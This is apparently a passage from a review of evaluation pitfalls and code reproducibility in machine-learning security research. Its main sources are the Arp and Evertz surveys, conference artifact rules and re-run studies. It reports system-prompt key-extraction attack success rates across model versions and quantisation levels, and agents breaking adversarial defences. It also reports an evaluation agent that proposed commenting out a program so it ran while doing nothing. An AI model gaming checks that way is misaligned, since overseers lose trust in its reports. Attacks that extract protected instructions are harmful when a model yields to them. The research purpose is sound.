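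Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present. They marked each pitfall as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers changed the pitfall definitions twice and rechecked the finished reviews each time. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

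A shorter version of the survey, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | No realistic test or discussion of practical limits | 47% |
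| Unsuitable measure | For example, accuracy alone when attacks are rare | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns irrelevant patterns that happen to separate the categories | 20% |
| Poor baseline | Few or no comparisons with other methods | 20% |
| Unsuitable threat model | No account of attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | The supposedly correct answers contain errors | 10% |
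| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test data | 10% |
| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and authors discussed only 22% of the cases. The figures depend heavily on whether partial cases count. For example, an unsuitable threat model was fully present in 17% of the papers and at least partly present in more than half.

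Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 authors from the 30 papers. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the papers, and all agreed that their own work might contain at least one pitfall. They named 2.77 pitfalls on average, fewer than the three or more that the reviewers found in every paper. Some authors may have judged their own work too leniently, and the reviewers may have misjudged some experiments.

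### How much the pitfalls changed results

Arp and colleagues then measured the effect of several pitfalls in four case studies, one of which tested two Android malware detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. Researchers often collect harmless apps from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues took the malware from Google Play too, Drebin's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6% and that of Opseqs fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Google Play's web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one. With that ratio, a detector that called every app harmless would have had 91% accuracy.

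Two other cases show the effect of a poor baseline. VulDeePecker, a neural network with 1.2 million parameters, found 81.8% of vulnerable code snippets at a false positive rate of 2.9%, while a simple linear classifier with 66,000 parameters found 96.3%. Kitsune, a set of neural networks for detecting network intrusions, detected 88.2% of malicious traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows detected 99.6%. The rule would probably do worse in practice, because it relied on normal traffic in the recording seeming to stop when the attack began. That made the test too easy to justify a complicated detector.

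The remaining case was about identifying programmers by their code. The data came from a competition in which 204 people solved the same eight problems, and many pasted the same personal template into every solution, including parts they didn't use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test programs, the accuracy of two classifiers fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. Retraining made a large difference, as it does in an ablation of a defence, because the classifiers had relied heavily on the templates but could do almost as well without them.

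Arp and colleagues chose these cases from areas in which they had published and intended them as demonstrations, so the cases don't show the average effect of a pitfall. They also did not measure the effect of an unsuitable threat model, the pitfall most closely related to the weak attacks that produced many false robustness gains.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey of research on language models. It covers 72 papers, selected from more than 1,000 candidates at four security and four software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024. This sample is more relevant to safeguards, since 38 of the papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The rest use the models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities.

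Fifteen researchers shared the work. Two of them rated each paper without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled 25 of the 648 ratings. Agreement was lower than in the earlier survey, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If chance alone would make two reviewers agree half the time, a kappa of 0.55 means they agreed on 77.5% of the papers. That level of agreement is good enough to show which pitfalls are common, but many individual ratings could have been different.

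The reviewers also used the label "likely present" for pitfalls they thought probable but found no explicit evidence of. The table gives the number of papers for seven of the nine pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Discussed by the authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version or numerical precision not stated | 53 | 9 | – | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 |
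| Claims about models that nobody tested | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Input longer than the model can read | 14 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| One fixed or vague prompt | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The other two pitfalls are training on unchecked internet text and training on text that language models wrote. Authors discussed 15.7% of all cases.

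All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, but the threshold for counting one was sometimes low. Sixty-two papers did not fully identify at least some of the models they used, and a single missing detail, such as the numerical precision of a downloaded model, was enough to count. Such an omission makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't make it wrong.

The leakage finding is also uncertain in 27 of the 47 cases, because the reviewers had no direct evidence that the model had trained on the test data. Evertz and colleagues looked for such evidence with PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. They call this strong evidence that the models had not trained on PrimeVul, which overstates the result. Membership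 inference often does little better than chance on documents known to be in a model's training data, so a model could easily have trained on this code without being able to reproduce it.

### Model versions and compression

Evertz and colleagues ran four experiments to measure the effects some of the pitfalls can have. In one, they repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The method's inventors had identified the model they used only as GPT-4.

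| Model | Accuracy | Share of hateful posts found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 61.5% |

These differences are large, but the comparison is partly unfair because Evertz and colleagues list the second model as GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in their paper, and the third appeared after the original study. The table therefore shows how large the differences can be when someone uses "GPT-4" loosely for several related models.

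Their test of resistance to attack is cleaner because it compares versions of a model that share a name. They put a secret key in the model's standing instructions, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 version. A team that tested its defence on the older version and the undefended baseline on the newer one could report a gain of 11.5 points from a defence that did nothing. The differences between versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were at most 1.5 points, and chance could explain them.

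Evertz and colleagues then repeated the attacks on models downloaded from Ollama and TheBloke at different levels of *quantisation*, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Model and source | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Not quantised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
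| Llama 2, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

One study concludes that strong quantisation appears to make models more vulnerable. This holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit Llama 2 model from Ollama was the hardest of all to attack. The model's source often mattered more than the number of bits. Attacks on 8-bit CodeLlama succeeded 14.3% of the time with one source and 63.3% with the other, so a paper that states the model and its precision but not its source may omit an important detail.

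### Leaked test data, cut-off code and repeated training

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding part of the test set to the training data of a model that detects vulnerable code. They scored the model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding 20% of the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and adding more raised it almost in proportion.

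They describe their experimental results as lower bounds on the harm, but the leakage result seems more likely to be an upper bound. Their model trained for ten passes on the test examples and their correct answers. A language model that trained once on the same code from the internet, perhaps without labels, would probably gain much less.

For the pitfall of overlong input, they counted how many vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens, the input limit of some models in the surveyed papers. Depending on the dataset, 42% to 65% did. If the faulty line comes after the limit, the model doesn't receive it. This could make a good method look worse than it is, whereas leakage makes it look better. A count that combines the two pitfalls hides this difference.

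The last experiment trained a small model on Python code, used its output to train the next model, and continued for ten generations. The first model assigned lower and lower probability to the later generations' code, and the variation between samples also grew. This is evidence that the loop degrades code generation. It is much weaker evidence about a paper that trains once on text from a better model, though that paper would still count as a case of the pitfall.

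### Why a count of pitfalls is not a count of false results

A count of papers with a pitfall doesn't show how many reached a wrong conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 papers have a certain pitfall. If it overturns the conclusion one time in 20, three papers are wrong, and if it does so four times in five, 48 are wrong. A survey would report 60 in both cases. Arp and colleagues say that all 30 papers they surveyed make valuable contributions.

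The count can also miss serious faults. Reviewers in these surveys mostly judge what authors have written, but the most damaging errors described so far were often in the code. For example, a reader would not detect the batch-size mistake in the Backpropagation Clipping paper from its figures alone. A paper that carefully described a weak attack could also pass every item about reporting.

To estimate how many results are false, researchers have to take a representative sample of papers, correct any faults and repeat the measurements. The AutoAttack study of 49 models came closer to doing this than either survey, because Croce and Hein attacked every model, including those whose papers gave no sign of a problem. The surveys are more useful for identifying which habits need to change. For example, leaving out the model version was the most common fault in the language-model papers and is one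 of the easiest to fix.

### What conferences require

Security conferences have mainly responded with rules about code. For its 2027 conference, USENIX requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that says where reviewers can find the code, data and models behind the paper, or explains why the authors can't provide them. Authors have three days after the deadline to upload the files and cannot change them after that. Authors who can make the material public must do so as a condition of acceptance, and a committee checks that it is available.

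ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has similar requirements. Reviewers may reject a paper if a main contribution depends on code that is missing without a convincing reason. The organisers also reject papers whose links lead to empty or dubious files. Authors who discover after the deadline that their code and paper disagree can't correct the paper and have to withdraw it. This rule protects reviewers from having to assess a paper that keeps changing, but it also gives authors a reason not to report a small discrepancy.

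Both conferences also ask for a threat model. CCS requires one in papers on the security and privacy of machine learning, unless the authors justify leaving it out. It must cover the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and how practical the attack is. USENIX lists the same four points on a separate page for machine-learning papers, and says that robustness papers need a deliberate adversary and that robustness to random noise is outside the conference's scope.

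| Conference | Mandatory | Optional | When the checks happen | Ablation or adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Code and data, or a reason for withholding them; public release where possible | Test that the code works and reproduces the results | Reviewers have the code before acceptance; a committee checks availability afterwards | Not required |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Code and data, or a reason for withholding them; a threat model for papers on machine-learning security | Test that the code works and supports the main results | Reviewers have the code before acceptance; the optional test comes afterwards | Not in the rules on code or threat models |
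| NDSS 2026, code evaluation only | Nothing | The whole evaluation | After conditional acceptance | Not part of the evaluation |

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist with questions on code, experimental settings and error bars. The answers help readers judge whether others could repeat an experiment and how much its results vary, but an error bar around accuracy under a weak attack does not measure how much further a stronger attack would lower that accuracy.

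The USENIX rules for 2027 also removed a submission category for replications. Careful replications that confirm an earlier evaluation will be harder to publish there, and they are already rare. A researcher who breaks a defence with a new attack may still have an original paper to submit.

### The badge system

Many conferences reward a good code release with a badge, often printed on the paper's first page. ACM CAIS's *Call for Artifacts* names three:

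- **Available** means that others can obtain the material.
- **Functional** means that it works.
- **Results Reproduced** means that the evaluators obtained the paper's main results with it.

A GitHub link is usually not enough to earn the first badge. DEBS's *Artifact Badging and Sharing for Accepted Contributions* explains that authors could change files on GitHub after the deadline, so ACM's guidelines call for a permanent archive. The secartifacts *Submission instructions* for USENIX Security 2026 have the same restriction.

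The deeper checks are usually voluntary and come late. At NDSS, authors can submit their code only after the conference has conditionally accepted the paper. In the summer round for NDSS 2026, the *Call for Artifacts* set the code deadline two weeks after authors received the decisions on their papers. Evaluators announced their own decisions on 8 September, two days before final papers were due. If the evaluators had found that a main result depended on a bug, the authors would have had almost no time to repeat their experiments.

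The committee also checks less than a reader might want to know about a defence. Backpropagation Clipping's code reproduced the paper's results, so it could have met the standard for all three badges despite the batch-size mistake. Badges are still valuable to critics, because outsiders need a permanent copy of working code to write an adaptive attack or a privacy audit.

### How reviewers can ask for more than the rules do

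Where no rule requires an adaptive attack, reviewers have to ask for one. ACM CCS gives them a basis for doing so by requiring that a paper's evaluation be linked to its threat model. If authors claim that their defence resists an attacker who knows how it works but test it only with a stock attack, a reviewer can object that the test does not support the claim. The objection is weaker if they claim protection only against an attacker without that knowledge.

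Arp and colleagues go further and recommend assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases, testing with white-box attacks where possible, and treating this analysis as mandatory in security research. But CCS also calls for threat models that could occur in practice. A reviewer might use this to dismiss a white-box test as unrealistic, although its purpose is to find weaknesses that a less informed attack would miss.

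The spread of adaptive attacks between 2017 and 2020 suggests that pressure from reviewers and colleagues can change what authors do without a written rule. A rule requiring only an adaptive attack would not have been enough, since most of the 13 defence papers that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined would have satisfied it.

Reviewers could catch more problems if they had access to the code before acceptance. They could run the attack on ten images without a perturbation limit, check whether the gradients are zero, or look at how a privacy program calculates its noise. These tests take much less work than developing a new attack and would have exposed several of the failures described in earlier sections. However, neither conference requires reviewers to run anything, and both say that reviewers need not read optional appendices, where authors often put their ablations.

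### Objections to stricter rules

A compulsory ablation with repeated training could require more than a hundred trained networks, which would favour large companies and rich universities. CCS accepts a representative subset when the data exceed about a gigabyte. A subset can show that the code runs, but it may be too small to check the result. With 100 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a reviewer could not confirm a gain of 2 points. A more reasonable rule might require one ablation of the part presented as new, with an attack adapted to each version.

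Hospitals and companies often cannot share their records. USENIX therefore accepts confidentiality agreements as a reason for withholding material, and CCS encourages authors to provide synthetic or redacted data instead. Testing a privacy defence on synthetic data could make the defence look safer than it is, because leakage is worst for unusual records, which a synthetic dataset is likely to leave out or smooth over. Releasing the trained model does not always solve the problem either, since membership inference might reveal whose records were in the training data.

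CCS lists the premature release of adversarial methods among the acceptable reasons for withholding material, and USENIX allows an exception for "adversarial risk". This concern is much more serious for an attack that works on a chatbot with millions of users than for one on a CIFAR-10 classifier that nobody uses. Researchers who propose a defence also have a conflict of interest, because their attack code is the part that critics most need to inspect. USENIX asks them to share withheld material with reviewers if they can. This helps, but reviewers missed the bug in Sabre, and an outsider with access to the code found it.

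Authors can comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS, a smaller conference, allows the Open Science appendix to consist of only an anonymous link. An author can truthfully tick a box for error bars after measuring variation between test images but not between training runs. Longer checklists also leave reviewers less time to judge the main claim. USENIX seems to have had a similar concern about ethics statements. It no longer requires one in every paper, and it wants authors and reviewers to reserve substantial effort for research with new or serious risks. A rule on defences could likewise require an adaptive attack, and a test of that attack, only from authors who claim that their model is more secure.

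## Studies that re-run the published code

Rules about publishing code help outsiders only if the code runs. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) tested how often it does, using more than eight person-years of work and 10,000 hours of computing.

### 744 papers at four security conferences

"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility" examined papers published from 2013 to 2022 at the four conferences that Arp and colleagues also surveyed, and kept every paper that trained a machine-learning model and reported a score for it. Many of these 744 papers have nothing to do with defending models, such as one that classifies website cookies to find violations of privacy law. The results therefore describe the field as a whole and don't show how reliable robustness or privacy defences are.

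The team found code for only 298 of the papers (40%), even after searching the web and the authors' sites. For each code release, they followed the instructions and spent at most an hour on repairs. If they had to train the model themselves, they stopped after ten hours, even if the authors recommended longer. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The table shows their combined counts for the four conferences.

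| Outcome | Code releases | Share of 298 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not run | 166 | 56% |
| Ran and gave the paper's results | 59 | 20% |
| Ran and gave different results | 11 | 4% |
| Ran, but lacked files, settings or usable output | 66 | 22% |

(The counts come to 302, so the study apparently counted a few releases twice.)

The 59 successes are about 8% of all 744 papers. But when a release ran and produced a number that the team could compare with the paper, it matched in 59 of 70 cases, or 84%. Releases that produced a wrong number were much rarer than releases that produced none.

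Most of the obstacles were mundane. The most common was a missing or outdated software package. Some releases from as late as 2022 needed a version of TensorFlow that the usual installer no longer provides. Other releases called functions from files that nobody had uploaded. One contained more than 70 files without instructions, and its main program was commented out (marked so that the computer ignores it). Another was supposed to demonstrate an increase in speed, but it printed only "DONE!". A third lacked its data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

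### What a failed run means for a defence

None of these faults shows that a paper's claim is false. A defence may work as described even if its code depends on a package that is no longer available. Because of the one-hour limit, the 166 failures probably include some code that someone more patient or more familiar with the method could have run.

The limits may be a particular problem for adversarial training. With ten PGD steps, it needs about eleven gradient computations for every one in ordinary training. Olszewski and colleagues also ran models on an ordinary processor unless the authors had specified other hardware, and ten hours on such a processor is very little time to train a large image network. If training stops early, the network may miss its published score even if everything in the paper is correct.

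A re-run can also reproduce the published scores without reproducing the gain. Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 50.80% for plain adversarial training and 51.91% for TRADES. A tolerance of 5% allows each figure to move by about 2.5 points, or by 5 if the tolerance is in percentage points. If a re-run swapped the two scores, both would therefore still count as reproduced, even though TRADES no longer showed a gain. To check a small gain, evaluators would have to reproduce the difference between the methods, training each several times.

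When code is missing or broken, other researchers have to rebuild the method from the paper, and many papers don't give enough detail to do so. Of the 744 papers, 312 fully described their training settings, 165 described some of them and 267 described none. These omissions matter because weight decay alone can change robustness by several points.

### Whether evaluation committees have helped

Many conferences now have an *artifact evaluation committee*, which tests code releases and awards the badges described in the previous section. To see whether these committees affect code sharing, Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, with the share from 2020 onwards. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the two periods and counts how often the resulting difference is at least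 as large as the observed one. This happened in 6.8% of shuffles (p = 0.068).

The test can't support their conclusion that the committees have yet to achieve their goals. USENIX was the only one of the four conferences with a committee during the study period, so the three conferences without one would dilute any effect there. The test is also weak. If it shuffled the ten yearly shares, as the description suggests, there are only 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, and a p-value of 0.068 means that about eight of them gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Even a smaller p-value would not have shown that the committees worked, because code sharing might have become more common over the decade without them.

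Checking the committees' decisions is a more direct test. In 2022, authors submitted code for 114 papers to the USENIX committee, and 65 of the papers earned the badge for reproduced results. Nineteen of the papers with badges were also in the sample of 744 and had publicly usable material. Olszewski and colleagues agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. With so few papers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%. Most disagreements came from packages that had changed or from files that the committee could open but the public couldn't, so they don't show that the committee was careless.

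### A second study, at four applied conferences

In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to four smaller conferences and to every security topic. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, have had committees since 2017. The other two, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P, had none and served as a comparison.

| | Leading conferences, 2013–2022 | Applied conferences, 2013–2023 |
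| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 744, all using machine learning | 2,009, on all security topics |
| Papers with code | 40% | 29% |
| Code releases that ran | 44% | 35% |
| Permitted difference from the published result | 5% | 10% |
| Papers with reproducible results | 8% | 3.9% |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others. The 3.9% covers only the 78 papers whose code ran and was designed to produce the paper's results, while many other releases were tools or demonstrations not designed to do so. Topic explains part of the gap in the other rows. Among the 324 machine-learning papers in the second study, 36% had code and 39% of those releases ran, which is close to the figures for the leading conferences. A machine-learning program usually prints an accuracy score anyway, but measuring the speed of a new network protocol requires writing a separate program.

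The share of papers at the applied conferences that had code rose from 3.3% in 2013 to 50.2% in 2023, and the share that had code that ran rose from 0.8% to 21.0%. Age may explain some of the increase in code that ran, because the older code had had up to ten years longer to stop working. But the increase in papers with code is too large for age to explain, even though Olszewski and colleagues found 56 dead links, more than half of them in papers from the most recent four years.

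At the two conferences with committees, 40% of releases ran at ACSAC and 20% at WiSec, a lower share than at either conference without a committee. Within ACSAC, code that had been through the committee ran more often than code that hadn't, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the committee there may have made no difference.

Olszewski and colleagues think the evaluation process explains this. ACSAC's authors exchange messages with evaluators for about a month and can fix problems as the evaluators find them. WiSec's authors submit a finished package, which the committee tests once. This explanation is sensible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The ACSAC interval is centred about 26 points higher than the WiSec interval, but a confidence interval for that difference would run from about −7 to 59 points. The conferences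 also differ in subject. WiSec is about wireless and mobile networks, and more than a quarter of its releases needed equipment or licences that the researchers lacked, compared with a tenth at ACSAC.

Authors also decide whether to submit their code to a committee. Those with tidy, working code are probably more willing to submit it, and their code would run more often even if the committee did nothing. Assigning papers to the committee at random would solve this problem, but neither conference did so.

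Badges were a fairly good sign of reproducibility, but not a guarantee. Of the 22 releases with a badge for reproduced results, about two-thirds still ran, a quarter did not, and the rest needed special hardware or software. One paper had all three badges, but its public code produced only supplementary figures. Some other papers had only the badge for working code, even though the researchers could reproduce their published results.

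### How many defences still run

The closest thing to a count for adversarial-example defences comes from AutoAdvExBench, the test of whether language models can break published defences. To build it, Carlini and colleagues needed as many working defences as they could find, and they report how many they lost at each stage:

1. They started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple word-based classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.
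2. A language model reduced those to 1,652 papers that might propose a defence.
3. They removed papers without a link to code and read the rest, which left 211 defences that differed from one another in ways that matter to an attacker.
4. They tried to run the code for each, usually for a few hours, and succeeded with 46 papers.

That is 22% of the 211. The reasons were familiar, such as outdated libraries and missing instructions. In many cases Carlini and colleagues couldn't recreate the software environment, and they stress that they are not calling the other papers wrong.

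The 22% is close to the 20% of releases that gave the right results in the 2023 study, but the two percentages measure different things. Carlini and colleagues wanted defences they could attack, and they don't say how close a score had to be to the published one. They also kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Those variants use fairly standard code, so including them all might have raised the success rate.

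The losses affect how to interpret the attack studies described earlier, because outsiders can rarely attack a defence they can't run. Unless they rebuild it, its published robust accuracy stays unchallenged. A defence may have gone unbroken for five years because it is strong, or because its code stopped working after the first year. To treat the absence of a successful attack as evidence of security, a reader would need to know whether anyone had run the defence and attacked it.

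Untidy code may also slow attackers down. Carlini and colleagues tested agents (language models that can run programs and react to the results) on 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 exercises from a self-study course, for which Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten published defences as simply as possible. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. A different model broke the most research implementations, 21%, but only 54% of the exercises. These results are for models available in early 2025. The two groups also contain different defences, so code quality may not explain the whole gap.

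### Eight intrusion detectors

*On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning* (Abrar, Shamail and colleagues, 2025) examines only eight systems, which left more time for each than a large survey would have. All eight were published at leading venues within the previous four years. They search for intruders in a *provenance graph*, a record of which programs on a computer started other programs, opened files or connected to the network. A neural network learns what normal activity looks like and flags activity that doesn't fit.

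Abrar and colleagues met the same obstacles as the larger studies, including incomplete code, unavailable data and unclear descriptions of the experiments. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) reports that a recent reproducibility study of such systems found many published results impossible to reproduce because code, data or essential details were missing. The one-hour limit is therefore probably not the only cause of the failures in the larger surveys.

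The systems would be hard to compare even with working code, because researchers score them differently. For example, an attack might involve 5 of the 10,000 programs, files and connections active in a 15-minute period. If the score counts periods, a detector that flags the whole period gets full credit, although an analyst would still have 10,000 items to search. Labels can also inflate a score. If the evaluator labels 200 neighbours of the five items as malicious too, a detector that flags 100 of the neighbours and none of the five is credited with 100 correct alarms and no false ones.

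Bilot and colleagues have put eight detectors into one program, with the same data preparation and the same labels for individual items. Users can swap components between detectors, which makes ablations easy. They can also repeat training to see how much the results vary, whereas most studies of these detectors report a single run. The program needs at least 100 GB of memory for the smallest datasets and 500 GB for the largest, so many outsiders still couldn't repeat the experiments on their own computers.

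### Language models that check code releases

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the slow work of setting up other people's code. A small language model reads the paper and the instructions and scores how reproducible the work appears. An agent then downloads the code into an isolated environment, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again until the program runs or it has no further fixes to try.

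They compared the verdicts with those of the 2023 study on 126 papers and report an accuracy of 72%. The percentages they publish correspond to these counts:

| | People got it to run | People did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toolkit got it to run | 9 | 11 |
| Toolkit did not | 24 | 82 |

The toolkit's 72% accuracy is no evidence that it can tell releases that run from those that don't, because answering "does not run" every time would be right for 93 of the 126 papers, or 74%. The toolkit found 9 of the 33 that ran (27%), and people agreed with 9 of its 20 positive verdicts (45%).

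The first stage is the weaker one. Heye and colleagues say it reliably passes on nearly all working releases, and in a test on 130 papers it passed on 53 of the 56 with working code, but also 71 of the 74 without it. It rejected only six papers, so it saved almost no effort.

The agent's score may understate its ability. People had marked a release as running only if it worked from its instructions alone, so an agent that repaired a broken release was marked wrong. Some of the 11 disagreements could be such repairs, and others could be false successes. In one early trial, the agent proposed commenting out an entire program, which then ran without errors because it did nothing. Heye and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to prevent this, but someone still has to check what a program computed, even when it runs without errors.

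The agents used Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini, both small and dated by 2026. A stronger agent would very likely get more code running, but even a weak one leaves an error log that can save a human evaluator some time.

A third part of the toolkit looks for the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues had recorded in 30 papers. Its accuracy was 90% or more for seven of the eight pitfalls it could test. Ten of the papers were used to set it up, which left only 20 for testing, so 90% means 18 correct answers. It checks only the text of a paper, so it would miss a bug in the code.

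### A reproduced number can still be wrong

Suppose a code release runs perfectly and prints exactly the robust accuracy in the paper. How much more confident should a reader be that the gain is real? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{real}\mid\text{same number})}{\Pr(\text{false}\mid\text{same number})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{real})}{\Pr(\text{false})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{same number}\mid\text{real})}{\Pr(\text{same number}\mid\text{false})}.$$

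The weight of evidence from re-running published code is the probability of reproducing the reported number if the security gain is real, divided by the probability of reproducing it if the gain is false. If a false gain comes from a weak attack or a bug included in the release, the code will produce the same number whether the gain is real or not. If both probabilities are 95%, the ratio is 1 and the re-run gives no evidence about whether the defence works.

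If a false gain came instead from a typing error or a lucky training run, a fresh run might match the published figure only 30% of the time, and the fraction would be 95/30, or about 3. Re-running the code is a good check for such errors, as long as the random seed changes. RepNoise, a safeguard for language models, matched its published numbers when the training data was in its original order but failed when Qi and colleagues shuffled it.

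Olszewski and colleagues say they did not check whether any program was correct, so a release with a bug like Sabre's or Backpropagation Clipping's could be among their 59 successes.

Code written to attack a defence can also contain bugs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, corrects the results of an earlier version. A bug had let the attack change images by up to 80/255, ten times the permitted 8/255. Re-running that code would have reproduced the wrong figures. The corrected attack still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, so the defence's claims failed anyway. Measuring the largest change in each altered image would have exposed the bug in seconds, but a plain re-run doesn't include that check.

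A new implementation is less likely to repeat a bug, because a second team working from the paper would have to make the same mistake independently. But it can introduce new mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. Olszewski and colleagues cite a study by Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from their text and matched the results of 62%. That is far above the 20% of code releases that gave the right results, but the papers and the effort per paper differed, so the gap doesn't mean that rebuilding a method is easier than running its code.
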